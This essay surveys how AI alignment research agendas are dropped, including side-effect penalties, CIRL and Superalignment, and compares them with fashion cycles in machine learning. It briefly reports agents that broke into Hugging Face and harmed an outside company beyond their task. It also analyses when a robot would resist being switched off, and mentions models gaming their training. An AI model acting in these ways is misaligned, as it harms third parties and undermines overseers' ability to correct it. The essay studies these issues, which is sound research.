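| It becomes ordinary engineering | RLHF becomes a standard part of training chatbots | It is useful now, though it may fail on stronger systems |

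Several of these often happen together, as three less famous cases show.

### Penalties for side effects

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot that breaks a vase as an example of a side effect. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so some researchers looked for a general penalty for disruption.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind worked out one version in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They defined the reachability of a state as the expected value of *γ*ᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get there by the best route and *γ* is slightly less than 1. With *γ* = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. As *γ* approaches 1, reachability becomes simply the chance of ever getting there. The penalty compares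 the agent's present position with a baseline, meaning the situation if it had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability now)

Suppose a room has four possible states, because the robot can be on the left or the right and the vase can be whole or broken. For simplicity, let *γ* be 1. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all four states. Once it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two in which the vase is whole, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. If a shortcut through the vase would earn the robot an extra 0.2, it will walk round instead.

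The baseline proved hard to choose. If researchers compare the present with the starting state, the robot may stop people from changing things, for example by taking away food somebody is about to eat. If they compare it with a world in which the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put the vase back to be smashed, because it would have been smashed without the robot. The "stepwise" version avoids this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment.

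In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a set of goals and penalised an agent for changing its ability to achieve them. A year later they reported that a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects in SafeLife, a simulated world much more complicated than the small grids on which they had developed the method. This was progress in Lakatos's sense, because the method worked beyond the setting it was developed in.

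The agenda faded soon afterwards, with no announcement like DeepMind's on SAEs. By 2023 Turner was studying how to steer language models through their activations. Language models probably drew attention away from the problem for two reasons, neither of which shows that the penalties were a bad idea. It is unclear how to list the reachable states of an agent that sends emails and edits code. Models also learn from human writing that people dislike broken vases, so researchers could hope that ordinary training would be enough.

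Arb Research's survey for the year to November 2025 has no entry for side effects. The closest work it lists includes a paper by Benjamin Plaut and colleagues on agents that ask for help when mistakes could be irreversible. But side effects are still a problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 harmed an outside company while working on a task that didn't require it.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

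In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, at Berkeley, described alignment as a game between a person and a robot, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the robot has to work this out from what the person does.

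In CIRL the person has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Harriet values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55 cents. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then her robot will make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she thought only about her own move, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. The robot would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.

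The same group used this uncertainty to explain why a robot might let a person switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

- If it goes ahead, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it lets the person decide, and the person always judges correctly, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

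The robot therefore leaves the off switch alone. But if the person makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, deferring is worth only 2, and above that error rate the robot would do better to ignore them. The robot also loses its incentive to defer once it is certain what the person wants. Ryan Carey pointed out in a 2017 MIRI paper that a robot with a mistaken idea of the possible rewards could become certain of the wrong thing and then resist being switched off.

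CIRL lost ground to RLHF, which is much easier to use. RLHF keeps less of the original idea because it gives the AI no built-in reason to treat the reward as uncertain or to defer to anyone. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues wrote in 2025 that assistance games had remained confined to simple settings because planning under so much uncertainty is intractable and because the robot needs an accurate model of how people behave.

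They then made some progress on both. Their assistant, AssistanceZero, helps people build structures in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures they want. With its help, people needed significantly fewer actions to finish a building. This is still a long way from a general assistant, but the result came nine years after the original paper and is the sort of late recovery Lakatos had in mind.

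Calling CIRL "dropped" would therefore be mostly wrong. Arb Research lists five recent outputs on assistance games and several funders, and the names it lists still include three of the four original authors. At the start of 2026, the agenda was small and mostly academic, while the industry used a simpler related method.

### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

OpenAI launched Superalignment in July 2023 with a four-year deadline. In its announcement, OpenAI warned that superintelligent AI could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" (quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). The plan was to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use many copies of it to work out how to align stronger systems.

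That December the team published its best-known experiments, led by Collin Burns, who had also developed the CCS probe. The team wanted to know whether people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves. They couldn't test this directly, so a small model took the people's place:

1. Train a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, on questions with correct answers.
2. Have it answer new questions, and keep its mistakes.
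3. Train a much stronger model, GPT-4, on those answers.
4. Train another copy of the strong model on the correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The team then measured how much of the gap the strong model had closed:

gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

For example, if the weak supervisor scores 60%, its student scores 84% and the model trained on correct answers scores 90%, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points between the supervisor and that model, or 80%. A student that copied its supervisor would score 60% and recover 0%.

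When the two models were furthest apart, ordinary training recovered about 25% of the performance gap between them on standard language tasks. Also training the student to keep its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. In predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to alignment in practice, ordinary training recovered only about 10%.

Burns and colleagues admitted that the comparison might be too optimistic. Future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because they learn from so much human writing. A model that did this would be the human simulator described in ARC's report on ELK. People can also do the tasks used in the experiments, so GPT-4's training data probably included many good examples.

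The results were mixed but promising, and the programme ended five months later. When Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI told Axios (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024) that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research teams, a change it had begun weeks earlier. Days later, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never given the team the fifth of its computing power it had promised. By August, Fortune had also listed Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu as having left, which brought the departures to at least five of the paper's twelve authors, including Sutskever and Leike.

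No one publicly said the agenda ended because weak supervision had failed. Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, and he continued similar work at Anthropic. Of the three cases, this agenda had the most encouraging recent experiment and the most abrupt end, so its results are a poor explanation for why it ended.

In late 2025 Arb Research found no named successor to the team at OpenAI. It estimated that 2 to 20 people were working on weak-to-strong generalisation worldwide and listed four outputs. One of these, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that models make increasingly similar mistakes as they become more capable, which is a problem for any plan that relies on one model to check another. Work on the team's larger aim, having AI systems take over alignment research, continued after the team ended. The 2026 paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about whether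 they can do so safely.

### Leaving without explaining

Researchers can rationally leave an agenda that nobody has refuted, because another project may be a better use of their next hour of work. Waiting for a refutation would be a mistake, since alignment research rarely produces one.

The harm comes when researchers drop an agenda without recording why. According to the survey's first edition, in 2023, alignment had almost no shared record of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". Its lead author thought the live agendas had changed completely in five years, but another researcher thought basically all of them were older than that and some had merely changed form. Better records would help settle this disagreement. The "Graveyard" in the 2025 edition has only two entries and doesn't explain why work on either stopped.

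Newcomers may then spend months rediscovering a known obstacle, or avoid a good idea because they assume it failed. The silence is understandable, since researchers get little credit for describing a dead end, employers may not want them to, and many agendas fade so gradually that nobody notices the right moment to write. A closing report from a famous team could even encourage herding, but if the report gives reasons, readers can at least check them.

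A useful report on a dropped agenda would cover the result, the researchers' confidence in it and what would make them return to the agenda. The result should include what nobody tested, and the report should separate a flawed idea from poor execution, which MIRI could not do when it abandoned its 2017 programme. This is easier if the researchers stated their assumptions at the start. *Disagreements about Alignment* suggests building on Dan Hendrycks' "X-Risk Sheets", which researchers attach to machine-learning papers to explain how the work might reduce catastrophic risk.

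For side-effect penalties, an invented report from 2021 might have read:

- *Result.* Penalties reduce damage in simulated worlds. Nobody knows how to calculate them for an agent that uses a computer.
- *Confidence.* There is an 80% chance that this calculation is the main obstacle, and a 20% chance that the idea itself would fail with very capable agents.
- *Conditions for return.* Models become able to predict the consequences of their actions well enough to make the comparison, or agents start causing serious damage outside their assigned tasks.

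The Hugging Face break-in would have met the last condition, and readers of the report would have known which old work to revisit.

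## Fashion in mainstream machine learning as a baseline

Mainstream machine learning is a useful comparison for alignment because its researchers can often find out which of two methods works better by running both on the same data. If they follow fashions anyway, some of alignment's turnover may be normal for this kind of research.

### Three cycles

By 1989 researchers had most of the algorithms behind modern deep learning, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection in a neural network to reduce its errors. Deep networks did not become a widely accepted research direction until more than two decades later.

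Meanwhile, many researchers preferred support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Training an SVM means solving a problem with one best solution, which an ordinary computer of the 1990s could find. SVMs use functions called kernels to draw curved boundaries. According to *Timeline* (2012), a statistical study of topics at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), research on kernels started there with three papers in 1996.

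In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) blames much of the delay on the available chips. Training a neural network mostly involves multiplying big tables of numbers. Standard processors did this badly because they moved data to and from memory through a single channel. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games and films, could do many of the multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

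Also in 2012, a neural network trained on two GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Many researchers then returned to neural networks. Nobody had shown that SVMs didn't work, and *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), a study of the machine-learning literature, reports that they stayed in wide use. It also reports that methods usually become popular after beating a benchmark by a large margin, as this network had. Someone who left neural networks in 1996 may have abandoned the better idea, even if the choice was sensible given the computers of the time.

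Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were dominant for a shorter time. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them in 2014 as a contest between two networks, one producing fake images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. The contest was hard to keep stable. Diffusion models avoid it by learning to remove noise from images, which lets them start from pure noise and produce an image step by step. A 2015 paper described the idea, but it drew little attention until a 2020 version produced good images. In 2021 two OpenAI researchers, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol, reported that diffusion models had beaten the best GAN on ImageNet images. Popular text-to-image products followed in 2022.

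Capsule networks faded without becoming dominant. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published the best-known version in 2017. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents both whether part of an object is present and how it is positioned. A nose capsule and a mouth capsule each predict where the face should be, and the network detects a face only if the predictions agree. Hinton's reputation probably helped the idea attract attention. But the 2017 version had an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, when the best ordinary networks had rates below 4%. Two years later, Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips, a problem Hooker describes.

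### The hardware lottery

An idea wins what Hooker calls the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Programming languages, like chips, can influence which ideas succeed. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which were well suited to symbolic AI but awkward for neural networks.

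Specialised chips make it more expensive to use unusual methods. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have paying customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises this concern about transformers, which may be crowding out diffusion-based language models.

Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The hardware lottery is also not strictly herding, because researchers who drop a method for being too slow are responding to a real constraint and could do so without copying anyone. They go wrong only if they conclude that the idea itself is bad. The same applies in alignment, where sparse autoencoders (SAEs) run on the matrix multiplications that GPUs do best, but no existing chip would make logical induction practical.

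### Progress that vanished in a fair test

A new method can look better because its inventor spent more time tuning it. Every method has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who tries 50 settings of the new method and one of the old should expect the best score from the new method to be about 4.5 points higher. If the next inventor does the same, they will report another gain of about 4.5 points, even if their method is no better either.

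In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) looked for this problem by using the same automatic tuner on three designs. One was the LSTM, from 1997, and another came from neural architecture search, in which a computer tries thousands of designs and keeps the best. The scores below are perplexities on a standard collection of text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

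| Design, at 24–28 million parameters | Earlier published score | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by architecture search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The oldest design went from last to first. It also came first on a second collection, and the designs were almost level on a third. Melis and colleagues couldn't rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but a parallel study by another team reached 57.3 with an LSTM.

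Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven kinds of GAN on four image datasets. They scored each GAN by how much its images differed statistically from real ones (lower is better). For each kind on each dataset, they tried 100 combinations of hyperparameters, then retrained the GAN 50 times with the best combination. Repeating the experiments would take almost seven years on a single GPU.

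| Images | Non-saturating GAN (2014) | WGAN (2017) | WGAN with gradient penalty (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6.8 | 6.7 | 20.3 |
| Clothing | 26.5 | 21.5 | 24.5 |
| Small photographs | 58.5 | 55.2 | 55.8 |
| Celebrity faces | 55.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any newer GAN consistently outperformed the 2014 one. This slightly understates the results for WGAN, which had a better average on all four image sets, though its lead on digits was negligible. Their finding that the ranking depended on the images and on how much computing power went into tuning is better supported. A "bad" GAN could beat a "good" one if it was tuned with much more computing power. They used one basic network design throughout, so the differences might have been larger with bigger networks.

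The clearest case is metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together and is useful for image search. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested 13 training objectives and one variant on three datasets, using the same network, careful tuning and ten final runs for each. Earlier papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. In the new tests on bird photographs, the contrastive loss found a nearest match of the right species 68.1% of the time, the best result of all 14. On cars it scored 81.8%, against 85.5% for the best newer method.

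Many of the false gains came from changing several things at once. One widely cited 2017 paper used a stronger network than its competitors, and on the bird photographs that network was already 7.6 points better before any metric learning. Most papers also had no separate validation data, so researchers chose their settings using the test scores.

Some of the low scores for older methods seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only a fraction of the available comparisons. From a batch of 32 images, it would have used 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers cited those scores instead of rerunning the old methods. This resembles an information cascade, since many papers repeated numbers that few researchers had checked.

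### Recent audits

Later studies keep finding the same faults. After R1 came out in January 2025, researchers soon published many methods for improving small versions of it with reinforcement learning. By April, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) had retested several in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. A popular mathematics test had only 30 questions, so one more correct answer added 3.3 percentage points to the score. Changing only the random seed made scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The improvements reported for the smallest models were all within the range of scores that the unimproved model could get by chance, though reinforcement learning worked better on some other models.

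In December 2025, *JustRL* reported that a simple recipe worked well on two small models and that adding popular techniques intended to improve it made the results worse. Both models were solving mathematics problems, so the finding may not apply much beyond that.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested claims that new optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, could train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. They found that correcting a single setting in a common recipe, the learning rate, could make AdamW itself twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast on models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Three of the four researchers had helped invent Sophia, one of the optimisers claimed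 to be twice as fast, so they were also checking their own work. A parallel study ranked the optimisers differently, apparently in part because it trained on smaller batches of data.

Language models may make such checks routine. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to build baselines for 36 prediction tasks from recent papers in leading scientific journals. They measured how much of the published model's advantage over a trivial guess each baseline recovered, and the median was 95.5%. If the trivial guess scored 50 and the published model 90, a baseline at the median would score about 88. On 12 tasks, the baseline equalled or beat the published model. Some baselines were small neural networks rather than very simple models, and Claude could read the published score for most tasks. But each baseline took at most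 half an hour to run, so lack of time is becoming a weak reason to omit one.

### Why weak comparisons survive

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, offer an explanation based on incentives, which they label speculative. Reviewers reward novelty, so researchers present several clever changes together without testing which ones helped. The field has grown so quickly that it lacks experienced reviewers. Journalists prefer claims of human-level performance, and investors sometimes fund a company because of one paper.

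Growth has continued since then, with ICLR submissions rising from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, according to Ellington and colleagues. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (2020) summarises discussions at a 2019 workshop, where researchers also complained that they had little incentive to write retrospectives on earlier work. Alignment researchers also have little incentive to write them.

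Some sloppiness can be defended. The 2012 ImageNet paper combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some turned out to be unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that waiting for those tests might not have been worthwhile, because the result was so important and the experiments were so expensive.

### How long topics last

Estimates of a topic's lifetime depend heavily on the method. *Paper Espresso* (2026) tracked AI topics month by month and found that they rise gradually but lose half their prominence within a month of their peak. Much of that fall could be noise, because the study included topics with as few as 15 papers. In most years, a topic that steadily averages two papers a month will have at least one month with four or more by chance. The next month will usually have two or fewer, so the topic will appear to have collapsed.

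Yearly figures from the main conferences show slower changes. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), large language models rose steeply from 2023 and by 2025 had overtaken reinforcement learning at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. Neural radiance fields, a method introduced in 2020 for building 3D scenes from photographs, peaked at the computer-vision conference CVPR around 2023. At NeurIPS, older subjects lost share but still accounted for many papers, much as interpretability did within safety research.

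Conferences have also become more alike. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that topics typical of ICLR, a conference centred on deep learning, became steadily more important at ICML and NeurIPS. Researchers copying one another would produce this pattern, but so would researchers responding independently to the same development, such as deep learning's success.

Biology offers a cleaner test of social influence. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied what happened to research areas after a leading life scientist died prematurely. Such a death isn't evidence against the scientist's ideas. Yet the scientist's collaborators published less in the area afterwards, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The scientist's presence had evidently affected who worked in the area, though this doesn't quite show that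 people had copied the scientist.

### Alignment beside the baseline

The table gives rough times from early enthusiasm to a fair test.

| Subject | Time to a fair test | Who ran it | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model design from architecture search | 8 months, to July 2017 | DeepMind and Oxford | Researchers moved to transformers |
| GANs | About 3½ years, to November 2017 | Google Brain | Work on GANs continued until diffusion models overtook them |
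| New metric-learning objectives | About 4 years, to March 2020 | Cornell Tech and Facebook AI | Contrastive losses spread through self-supervised learning, for other reasons |
| New optimisers, starting with Sophia | Over 2 years, to September 2025 | Stanford, including Sophia's inventors | A few developers adopted new optimisers |
| Reinforcement learning on small versions of R1 | 3 months, to April 2025 | Tübingen and Cambridge | *JustRL* was still finding needless additions in December |
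| SAEs | 13 to 18 months, to between October 2024 and March 2025 | DeepMind's team and others | DeepMind's team moved on and many others stayed |

By this standard, alignment researchers tested SAEs reasonably promptly. But the times depend on where one starts counting. WGAN, for example, was less than a year old when Lucic and colleagues tested it. The table is also biased towards famous disappointments, and leaves out methods that passed their tests or that nobody tested.

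DeepMind's response to the SAE results looks unusual. In the mainstream cases, a disappointing audit rarely led researchers to abandon a topic. Some of the same team published a second critical study of GANs, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018), and *StudioGAN* (2022) was still pointing out unfair comparisons. Researchers left GANs in large numbers once another method made better images. DeepMind's team moved away from SAEs mainly because its own results were disappointing, before it had an equally clear replacement.

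Alignment is much smaller than mainstream machine learning and has fewer sources of funding, which makes the comparison less reliable. Perhaps 50 to 100 people worked on SAEs and similar methods in 2025, while NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions that year. In such a small field, one laboratory's decision can look like a change in the whole field. Research on neural networks survived its unpopular years partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a programme led by Hinton in 2004. If an alignment agenda loses its main employer or funder, there may be nobody else to support it.

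Alignment also has no shared benchmark like ImageNet. Diffusion models could beat GANs on a measure that researchers on both sides already used, whereas supporters of SAEs and of linear probes disagree about what counts as a good result. This disagreement leaves more room for fashion, but it also means a researcher can lose an argument about priorities without having ignored evidence.

Alignment research isn't independent of mainstream machine learning. Alignment researchers borrowed reinforcement learning and sparse dictionaries from elsewhere, and took up chain-of-thought monitoring because developers had started building models that reason in text. When mainstream researchers change direction, alignment researchers often have to follow, since they study the systems that mainstream methods produce. Some of the turnover in alignment therefore comes from changes in mainstream research, including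 any that began as fashion.

A rate of turnover similar to machine learning's would not show that alignment researchers aren't herding. If a fifth of the researchers in each field changed topic every year, and half of the moves in machine learning were copying, the share of copying in alignment could still be far higher or lower. The comparison does weaken the argument that alignment must be unusually prone to fads because its agendas rise and fall within a few years, since agendas in machine learning do too, even though that field has much better tests.

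## How fast agendas should turn over

Alignment's turnover can be compared with that of mainstream machine learning, but machine learning's own rate may be too fast or too slow. Researchers can switch agendas so readily that they abandon good ideas before those ideas have had time to work, or so rarely that they keep working on bad ones. Statisticians have studied a simplified form of this trade-off, the bandit problem, since the 1950s.

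### The bandit problem

A gambler faces a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that pay out at different rates. The gambler doesn't know the rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Exploring an unfamiliar machine means giving up what the best machine so far would have paid.

Suppose a researcher has a familiar agenda that yields 0.3 units of progress a year. A new agenda has a 10% chance of yielding 2.0 a year and otherwise yields nothing, and a year of work on it will reveal which. On average it yields 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2 a year, so a researcher with only one year left should ignore it. With more time, she can test it and then work on whichever agenda is better:

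average yield after the test = 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.47 a year

She loses 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 by running the test and gains 0.47 − 0.3 = 0.17 in each later year. She makes up this loss in about 0.6 years, so testing is worthwhile if she has more than about 1.6 years in total. If the test takes two years, she needs about 3.2.

| Years available | Familiar agenda only | One-year test first | Two-year test first |
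|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 2.08 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 4.43 | 4.16 |

Nine times out of ten, she will drop the new agenda after a year. A good explorer would behave this way, though an outsider might think she was chasing fashion.

Shorter AI timelines make exploring less attractive, though uncertainty about them reduces this effect. If the researcher thinks timelines of one year and ten years are equally likely, testing loses 0.1 in the first case and gains 1.43 in the second. She should therefore still test, even if she counts progress in the one-year case ten times as heavily, as Christiano's 2016 argument might suggest.

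Faster tests make exploring more attractive. The time she needs is always about 1.6 times the length of the test, so a two-week test, which DeepMind's interpretability team aims for, would be worthwhile if she had more than about three weeks. But a quick test is usually less reliable. If it misses a good agenda half the time, a failure lowers the chance that the agenda is good only from 10% to about 5%. The test is still worth running because it takes so little time, but a field that treated each failure as final would abandon half its good agendas.

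Slow tests are a poor choice when AI is changing quickly. Suppose a new kind of model arrives a year after the test ends and makes the result irrelevant. The researcher can then gain at most 0.17 from testing, which is enough to make up for what she gives up to run a one-year test, but not the 0.2 she gives up to run a two-year test. But change can also make a rejected idea worth testing again, as graphics chips did for neural networks.

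### From one researcher to a field

If ten researchers share their results, only one of them needs to run the test. It still uses up 0.1 units, but all ten can use the answer, so the group gains 1.7 units a year and makes up for the test in about three weeks. But each researcher would prefer that somebody else run it, which economists call a free-rider problem. With 18 months left, the test would gain the group 0.75 units, yet it isn't quite worthwhile for any one of them to run it.

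Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, uses the history of chemistry to illustrate a different problem. Around 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favoured the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a special substance, and by 1804 it was dead. In a passage quoted by the post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and that at noon an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch as soon as they heard the result. Each would be acting sensibly, but nobody would be developing the other theory, which would be almost as likely to be right.

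An invented example shows how much can be lost this way. Ten teams are trying to solve a problem, and exactly one of two methods, A or B, will work. Given the evidence, there is a 60% chance that it is A and a 40% chance that it is B. Each team using the right method has a 30% chance of success, independently of the others.

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
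| 10 | 0 | 58% |
| 9 | 1 | 70% |
| 7 | 3 | 81% |
| 6 | 4 | 83% |
| 0 | 10 | 39% |

If every team picks A, the method more likely to work, the field does much worse than it could. The first team to try B adds 12 percentage points to the chance of success, while the tenth team on A adds less than one.

Kitcher and Michael Strevens thought ambition could help divide teams between research programmes. Under science's priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. With all ten teams on A, each has about a 6% chance of being first, but a team that moves to B would have a 12% chance. If teams care only about credit, they will keep moving until seven are on A and three on B, which is close to the best split. Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the rule is especially well suited to dividing resources efficiently between programmes.

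This works only if the teams judge the odds well and know what the others are doing. If they all wrongly believed that A had an 80% chance, none would leave it. Michael Weisberg says on his project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon have criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's models. The priority rule also systematically discourages replication, according to *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), because whoever comes second gets little or nothing. Rewarding discovery might therefore spread teams across many agendas without showing which of their results are real.

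Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, offered a different model, in which researchers explore a landscape of possible approaches without knowing where the good ones are. Followers take up approaches that others have tried, and mavericks avoid them. Mavericks made followers more productive, so a mixture of the two was ideal in many areas of research. On this model, a few people working on unfashionable alignment agendas could help even colleagues who never join them.

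### Does less communication help?

Researchers may also keep a wider variety of approaches if they hear less about one another's results. Zollman (2007) simulated small groups of researchers choosing between two treatments. The old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the researchers know only that the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, everyone tries their preferred treatment 1,000 times, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

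A thousand trials are too few to reveal such a small difference, and in about 46% of batches the better treatment will succeed less than half the time. If everybody sees the same unlucky batches, they may all give up on the better treatment and so get no new evidence that could change their minds. These researchers can all reach the wrong conclusion even though they see one another's results, whereas people in an information cascade see only one another's choices.

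Zollman found that groups did better when each researcher heard from only two neighbours. Somebody was then more likely to continue with the new treatment and eventually persuade the rest, though this took longer. In a later version of the model, stubbornness also helped, because researchers with strong initial beliefs didn't give up after a few bad results. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

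The groups benefited from transient diversity, variety that lasts long enough for people to test the options and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other things known to help groups, including inertia and garbled communication, work the same way. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that such mechanisms can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

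The case for less communication has since weakened. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. With ten researchers, the benefit of less communication fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, fully connected groups found the better treatment 99.12% of the time, in 20 rounds on average. Groups where each researcher had two neighbours always found it, but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that less communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data and two nearly equal options.

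The best-known historical example is also doubtful. In 1954 a study of 1,180 people found no bacteria in the human stomach, and philosophers have blamed it for delaying the discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers by about 30 years. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language papers from the previous decade and found that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory by then. One of their searches found only ten papers that mentioned bacteria, most of them on other subjects, and more than 600 that mentioned surgery. Radomski and colleagues think that other examples will be hard to find, because misleading results usually lead some researchers in a field to abandon an idea, but not all of them. The results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split the field in this way.

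Some parts of alignment may still meet Rosenstock's conditions, since only a handful of people work on some agendas and there is little evidence. But keeping results secret to preserve variety would make it harder for others to learn from them. MIRI's private research programme was isolated enough to preserve variety, but outsiders learned little from its failure, whereas in Zollman's groups the results eventually reached everyone. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather preserve variety by having researchers keep investigating options that seem less promising, and by setting standards for how much evidence people need before they confirm or reject a theory.

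### Advice for the next researcher

DeepMind's interpretability team describes its disagreement with curiosity-driven researchers as one about how to balance exploring and exploiting. It still wants ambitious reverse-engineering to be one bet among many. Its advice to be more pragmatic is meant for the next researcher, so it can be right for that person even if the whole field shouldn't follow it. In the example with ten teams, moving teams from A to B helps until four have moved. If all ten moved, the chance of success would fall from 58% to 39%.

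The team says it looks forward to a time when pragmatic work is no longer neglected, but it gives no number at which the advice should change. Newcomers who read the same post in the same month can't easily tell how many others are following its advice. Regular estimates like Arb Research's would help if they were more precise.

Researchers who leave an agenda may not be able to return to it later, because the skills may be hard to rebuild. One critic of DeepMind's programme feared that the next generation of researchers would give up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence before they knew what they were giving up. Older researchers who abandoned that goal at least knew what progress towards it would feel like. The risk of losing such skills is a reason to keep a small team on an ambitious agenda even when most people should leave.

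Christiano's case for ARC resembles the bandit example because it combines a 10% chance of success with a good chance of recognising failure within 6 to 12 months. With the invented yields above, a test of that length would be worth running if researchers had more than about 10 to 19 months in total. His test is less conclusive than the one in the example, because a year without recognised failure would not mean that ARC had succeeded.

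### Portfolios of long shots

A funder can support several agendas at once, so it should ask how much each one adds to the rest. Christiano thinks most conventional alignment research is valuable but that its methods are likely to fail together. For instance, if very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up, every method that relies on adjusting the training will fail.

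Suppose there is a 25% chance that all of a funder's existing projects fail, the middle of Christiano's range for current methods. A new project that works only if one of the existing ones does adds nothing to the chance that at least one project succeeds, even if it has a 75% chance of working. An independent project with a 10% chance of working raises that chance from 75% to 77.5%.

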